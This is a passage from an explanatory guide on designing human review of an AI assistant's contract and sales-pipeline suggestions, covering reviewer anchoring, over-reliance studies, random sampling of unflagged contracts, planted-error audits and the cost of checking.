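For the pipeline, an employee can take a sample of accepted suggestions and look for something the customer said or did that supports each one, such as agreeing to a date for the presentation. The company should also check whether its percentages still hold. If deals that reach "presentation scheduled" through a suggestion close only 45% of the time, the ten deals should count for $900,000 at that stage instead of $1.2 million. Ten deals are too few to show this, but a year of labelled deals might be enough.

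When the employee finds that one deal moved because of an unanswered invitation, she can use the labels to find the other nine with the same kind of source. She asks the seller to move all ten back, which takes $400,000 off the weighted pipeline. Without the labels, she would have corrected one deal and left $360,000 of the error in the forecast.

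## Designing an approval step that catches errors

A seller can correct a deal's stage weeks later, but changing a signed contract requires the customer's consent. Contracts need an approval step that catches mistakes before they take effect, and simply requiring somebody to check the output is not enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams describes, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently, but a lawyer still filed documents containing invented material. The policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task needed.

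### Sorting decisions and limiting the queue

The authority table sorts decisions mainly by value, but the company should also consider how easily it could undo each one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important test of how much a machine may do without approval, because an error that people can undo is only a setback.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
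| --- | --- | --- |
| Low value | The next step on a small deal: accept it automatically and audit a sample | A customer's confidentiality agreement: one lawyer decides on the flagged terms before signature |
| High value | The stage of a $400,000 deal: the seller decides, and the manager checks a sample | Uncapped liability: each approver reads the contract before seeing the assistant's report |

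Some decisions get harder to undo with time. A seller can move a deal back a stage in seconds, but that won't reverse a hire the finance director has already made because of the forecast. The sales manager therefore checks her sample before the forecast closes.

The company also has to limit how many approvals one person handles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people who must approve many items catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample properly. No study gives the right limit for contracts, so the company sets one by timing a few careful reviews. If each takes an hour, it allows a lawyer five full reviews a day, or about 100 a month, which leaves time for negotiation and other work. Sellers probably need no limit on stage suggestions, since even Salesforce's 80 or so a month is about four per working day.

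When more contracts arrive than the limit allows, the extra ones wait or go to another lawyer. If the queue keeps growing, the head of legal can exempt some type of contract from full review, and she records that decision under her own name. Otherwise the lawyers will probably skim some contracts to keep up, and nobody will know which ones.

### What the reviewer sees first

For each flagged term, the lawyer's screen should show the customer's clause, any definitions it relies on, and the playbook's position. The assistant's label and proposed redline should stay hidden until she has marked the clause as standard, fallback or refused. She then compares her answer with the assistant's and decides.

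The source text deserves more space than the assistant's reasons. In Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues' *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), law students working on legal complaints saved time with highlighted passages but not with summaries. Explanations can even do harm. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, without improving how well people and AI performed together.

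Hiding the label at first should reduce anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made estimates after seeing an anchoring number either before or after the relevant information. On average, their estimates fell about half of the way from the anchor to the true value when the number came first, and about two-thirds of the way when it came afterwards.

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images and then saw an AI's. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. Recording the reviewer's first answer lets the company check later how often she changed her mind and whether she was right to.

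Marking a clause before seeing the assistant's label might take a minute, but it won't catch clauses the assistant left out. So when a decision is both high in value and hard to undo, the lawyer reads the whole contract before opening the report.

### When the assistant should enter the work

It might seem safest to keep the assistant away until the lawyer has finished thinking. A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota suggests that an early start can help. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, gave about 100 second- and third-year law students four tasks on one legal problem. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the design:

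| Task | Time limit | AI-first group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a memo that draws a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six closed-book questions | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

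Students who used AI first finished their first memos sooner and wrote better ones, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They understood the law no less well in the closed-book test, and their second memos, written without AI, were better than the control group's. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse once they lost AI, because they wouldn't have absorbed the material.

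Better notes may partly explain the AI-first group's advantage, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He takes this to mean that AI gave the students a better understanding of the rule, but better notes would produce the same result. Either would help a lawyer who starts a review with an accurate outline of the contract.

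But the outline has to be accurate. The researchers told students to check Gemini's work against the sources, but they measured how well the students understood and applied the law, not whether they caught Gemini's mistakes. The trial also lasted only three hours, so it can't show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills.

In the last task, every student used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos improved, while strong ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left let the AI blur their precise wording, though he calls this speculation. No group revised without AI for comparison, and some of the pattern could arise because unusually high and low scores tend to move towards the average when people are tested again.

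For the example company, the trial supports using the assistant early to list the documents, collect the definitions and show where the contract covers each playbook topic. The lawyer then decides the terms herself. She should be more careful about asking the assistant to polish an agreed redline on the last evening of the quarter, when she could easily miss a change from "and" to "or". The paper advises lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired.

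The trial's students could check a short set of sources, but some contracts raise questions that the reviewer doesn't understand. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to evaluate AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues. The company therefore shouldn't assign approvals to its newest lawyer just because the assistant has done most of the work.

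### Tests of measures against over-reliance

The simplest measure, a warning that the assistant can make mistakes, has done poorly in recent testing. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) bases its conclusion on a randomised trial in medical education. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two possible reasons: people stop noticing a message that appears on every answer, and some may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

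AI errors can also mislead people who have been trained to use AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

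A better display may improve speed and confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked its lawyers whether they liked such a screen would probably judge it a success even if it didn't make their reviews more accurate.

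In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how bonuses and the effort of making a correction affect people's checking of AI output. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly differed between the two groups.

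In contract review, accepting a wrong term usually does more harm than questioning a correct one, so the company should avoid making rejection harder than acceptance. It could have the lawyer enter the cap and its page number whether they accept or reject the assistant's answer. Beck and colleagues didn't test this, but it removes the shortcut their participants seem to have taken. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, so the assistant's strongest supporter in the legal department shouldn't be its only reviewer.

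Prompts that force people to think have had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* reports that earlier studies found they could reduce over-reliance, though people disliked them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth saw no prompt.

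People asked to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those asked the "what if" question, but none of the prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with having no prompt. The assumptions prompt ranked last for accuracy in the paper's adjusted analysis, which conflicts with the raw figures. Participants found both prompts together most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly improve their results.

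Asking reviewers a specific question may help more than asking them to think. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks and had not looked for evidence of particular faults. For a liability clause, the lawyer could answer questions such as "Which losses does the cap exclude?" Nobody seems to have tested this on contracts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the company will have to measure for itself what works.

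Reviewers also need to be free to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where an organisation measures staff by how much they process, overriding a system should not harm an employee's career. The example company therefore doesn't rank its lawyers by the number of contracts they approve. An unanswered request counts as not approved, even on the last day of the quarter. A seller can appeal a refusal to the general counsel, but can't take the contract to a second lawyer for a different answer.

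### The contracts nobody opens

Reviewers can only catch mistakes in the contracts they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

Suppose that 60 of the example company's 300 contracts this month have a problem term. The assistant flags 54 of them and raises no false flags. Lawyers who open only the flagged contracts will miss the other 6, however carefully they read. Those 6 are among 246 contracts that look routine.

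A lawyer now picks 25 of the 246 at random and reads them in full. The chance that the first has no problem term is 240/246, because 240 of them are clean. If it is clean, the chance for the next is 239/245, and so on for 25 contracts:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (240/246 × 239/245 × … × 216/222) = 1 − 0.522 = 0.478, or about 48%

| Contracts in the sample | Chance of including at least one of the 6 | Average number included | Hours, at one each |
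| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 48% | 0.6 | 25 |
| 50 | 75% | 1.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 96% | 2.4 | 100 |
| 246 | 100% | 6 | 246 |

Doubling the sample from 25 to 50 raises the chance of finding at least one problem term by 27 percentage points, and doubling it again to 100 adds only 21. Even a sample of 100 leaves between three and four of the six problem terms unread on average, so a high chance of finding one doesn't mean a high chance of finding all six.

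The reader also has to notice the term. The law students who checked court files without an assistant caught about three-quarters of the real defects. At that rate, the chance of at least one discovery in a sample of 25 falls from 48% to about 38%.

If the lawyer finds no problems in a sample of 25 contracts, that is weak evidence that the others are fine. Even if the lawyer never misses anything, as many as 26 of the 246 contracts could have problems, at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence gets stronger if the company keeps sampling. If the assistant misses 6 problem contracts every month, three monthly samples of 25 have an 86% chance of including at least one of them.

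Checking unflagged cases also makes the company less dependent on the assistant's accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and counted how many jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions would meet the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 by also reviewing some unflagged ones. If it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Reviewing unflagged cases still helped because some errors were of a kind the AI couldn't detect. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

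### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some. An administrator copies a contract that has already been reviewed, changes the assistant's report so that it wrongly calls a 24-month cap standard, and puts the copy in a lawyer's queue. The administrator keeps a list of the planted errors and removes each copy before anyone can send it to a customer. Because the company already knows the cap is not standard, it can count the lawyer's approval as a missed error.

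The planted errors should vary in difficulty. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to spot. If a company plants only typing errors, its lawyers could score excellently while missing every misapplied definition. Lawyers may also learn to recognise the planted contracts.

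Another problem is that a few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If a lawyer catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The company needs several months of results before it judges her, but it should use the early results to improve the screen or shorten her queue.

Time per item can expose reviews that didn't happen, such as when someone approves a 40-page contract in 30 seconds. But a normal time doesn't show that the review was good. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether their answer was right or wrong.

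A rejection rate means little unless the company compares it with the assistant's measured error rate. If the blind test shows that 10% of the assistant's suggestions are wrong and a lawyer rejects 1%, she must be accepting at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones. If she rejects 10%, the rate alone doesn't show whether she rejected the wrong suggestions or some of the correct ones. Microsoft's acceptance rate has the same limitation. If the company sets a target rate, sellers and lawyers will also learn to aim for it.

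If two reviewers work separately, their results can be used to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 12 problem terms in a set of contracts, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first's 12, or two-thirds. If her 10 are also two-thirds of all the problem terms, there are 15 in total. Together the reviewers found 14, so they probably missed one. The estimate depends on the reviewers working independently. If both started from the assistant's report, they may agree closely because they missed the same clauses.

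The company should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because by then people will be used to the tool.

| Result | What the company stops |
| --- | --- |
| Three or more missed terms in a random sample of 25 | Treating unflagged contracts as routine, until the assistant passes a new blind test |
| Even one missed clause that removes the liability cap | Relying on the assistant for liability clauses, and lawyers recheck those clauses in recent contracts |
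| Lawyers catch fewer planted errors with the assistant than without it | Showing its suggestions to reviewers |
| Reviews take as long with the assistant as without it, including corrections | Using it for that task, unless it clearly catches more errors |

If the assistant missed only 6 of the 246, a sample of 25 would include three or more of those misses in about 1.5% of months, so finding three or more strongly suggests a higher miss rate. Finding two would be less alarming, since two or more would turn up by chance in about 12% of months. The planted-error comparison requires some lawyers to review copies without the assistant, which also keeps them in practice.

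### What the checking costs

Assistants can save lawyers a lot of time. In a randomised trial of tools from 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students' productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. But the gain shrinks when somebody has to check everything. OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete a set of professional tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reports that when experts reviewed GPT-5's output and redid the failures, the work went only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo calculates that the reviewing time alone would have limited the gain to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes.

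Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

At the example company, lawyers who read only the 54 flagged contracts save 246 hours compared with reading all 300, but they miss 6 problem terms. That is 41 hours saved per missed term, or $4,100 at $100 an hour. Full review is worth the money if a missed term costs more than $4,100 on average. If lawyers reading all the contracts would notice only three-quarters of the problem terms, the threshold rises to about $5,500.

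| Approach | Hours a month | Unflagged problem terms found before signature | Found after signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read all 300 contracts | 300 | 6 | 0 |
| Read 54 flagged contracts and a random 25 others | 79 | 0.6 on average | 0 |
| Read 54 flagged contracts, approve the rest automatically and audit 25 later | 79 | 0 | 0.6 on average |

The figures assume that lawyers notice every problem term in the contracts they read. Sampling before signature and auditing afterwards take the same number of hours. An audit doesn't delay deals, but when it finds a bad term, the company has to ask the customer to change a signed contract. A later audit therefore suits deal stages and unchanged confidentiality agreements, but is a poor choice for liability caps.

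Random sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the assistant misses something, since finding each mistake takes about 41 hours of reading. Lawyers therefore also read every contract above a certain value, which the $4,100 threshold helps to set. Suppose the customer who pays $85,000 a year gets a 24-month liability cap instead of a 12-month one, and nobody notices. The company's possible loss rises by $85,000. If there is a 5% chance of a claim that large, the expected cost is $4,250, slightly above the threshold, so contracts worth about $85,000 a year or more should be read in full.

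If 40 of the unflagged contracts are that large, the lawyers read those, the 54 flagged ones and a random 25 of the remaining 206. That takes 119 hours instead of 300. Two lawyers can do it within their combined limit of 200 full reviews a month, but reading all 300 contracts would require a third lawyer.

A company choosing between assistants should compare how much review each would need as well as how accurate each is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 300 contracts, that would mean about 118 reviews for the first system and 89 for the second.

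As assistants improve, the company will want to check less, but it should wait until it has its own evidence. Lijo used AI models as reviewers to test the effect of trusting a tool too much. When the prompt gave an error rate that was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less sharply, but a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy could have a similar effect on a busy lawyer. At 25 random contracts a month, the example company would need a year to collect 300 clean ones, the same number as in its blind test, and it would have to start again if the model changed.
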